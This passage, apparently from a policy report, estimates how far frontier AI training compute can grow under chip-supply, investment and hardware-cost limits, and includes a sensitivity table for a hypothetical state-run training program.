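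The supply of chips sets a stricter limit. Training runs can grow faster than chip output only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In 2025 a leading run used about 2.5 percent of installed capacity, so that share could still rise a lot. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase would take five years.

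Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. With spending held flat, cheaper chips would take more than eleven years to raise compute a hundredfold. Epoch AI calculated that once the leading developers can no longer expand their share, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require worldwide AI investment to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $4 trillion in 2029, roughly a tenth of American GDP. Private AI investment would then be comparable to early Cold War defense spending as a share of GDP, which is hard to imagine unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

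A program that can wait would still save a lot from falling hardware prices. *AI in 2030* projected that the largest runs of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. Such a run would use roughly 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the figure in the 10 percent row. Buying the hardware to do it in 100 days would cost about $1.9 trillion today. Most of the difference disappears if price-performance keeps improving by 49 percent a year until mid-2030, which cuts the cost by a factor of four, and if the run lasts nine months instead of 100 days, which cuts it by a further factor of 2.7.

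Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, reached the same $200 billion for the leading system of 2030 by a different method, extending the growth of the largest systems since 2019. The performance of those systems rose 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold, so price-performance improved by only about 32 percent a year. The 49 percent figure covers a shorter period that includes the arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which followed more than a year of almost no improvement. The 32 percent rate may therefore be safer for long forecasts.

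### Which assumptions matter most

Several choices about how the program uses its chips affect training compute more than doubling its budget would. The table shows how each would change the 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the top row.

| Change in assumption | Effect on compute |
|---|---|
| State also controls the five companies' purchases | 6 times as much |
| Program saves up three years of purchases | 4.7 times as much |
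| Program puts only a fifth of its chips on the run | One-fifth |
| Run lasts nine months | 2.7 times as much |
| Run uses 16-bit numbers | Half |
| Chips per gigawatt match OpenAI's fleet in 2025 | 15% less |
| A gigawatt costs $47 billion | 13% less |
| GDP is $31 trillion | 6% less |

The one-fifth figure is based on how companies seem to divide their compute. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If it trained a model with 2.5 percent of world capacity, the share a leading run then used, it put roughly a fifth of its chips on that run and kept the rest for customers, experiments and other models. A state program with no customers could put a larger share on one run, but it would need to pause its experiments to use every chip.

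The factor of 4.7 for saving up three years of purchases assumes that price-performance keeps improving by 49 percent a year. At Berg and Ho's rate of 30 percent, the factor would be 4.0. A program at 0.4 percent of GDP could reach about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by saving up three years of purchases and then training for nine months. That is more than a program at 3.6 percent would reach by training for 100 days on one year's purchases.

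A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be 29 times larger after 2.1 years. A state that built from scratch would therefore lose more ground to its rivals during construction than it could gain by raising its budget 25-fold, from 0.4 to 10 percent of GDP. It could avoid most of that delay by buying or requisitioning companies' existing data centers.
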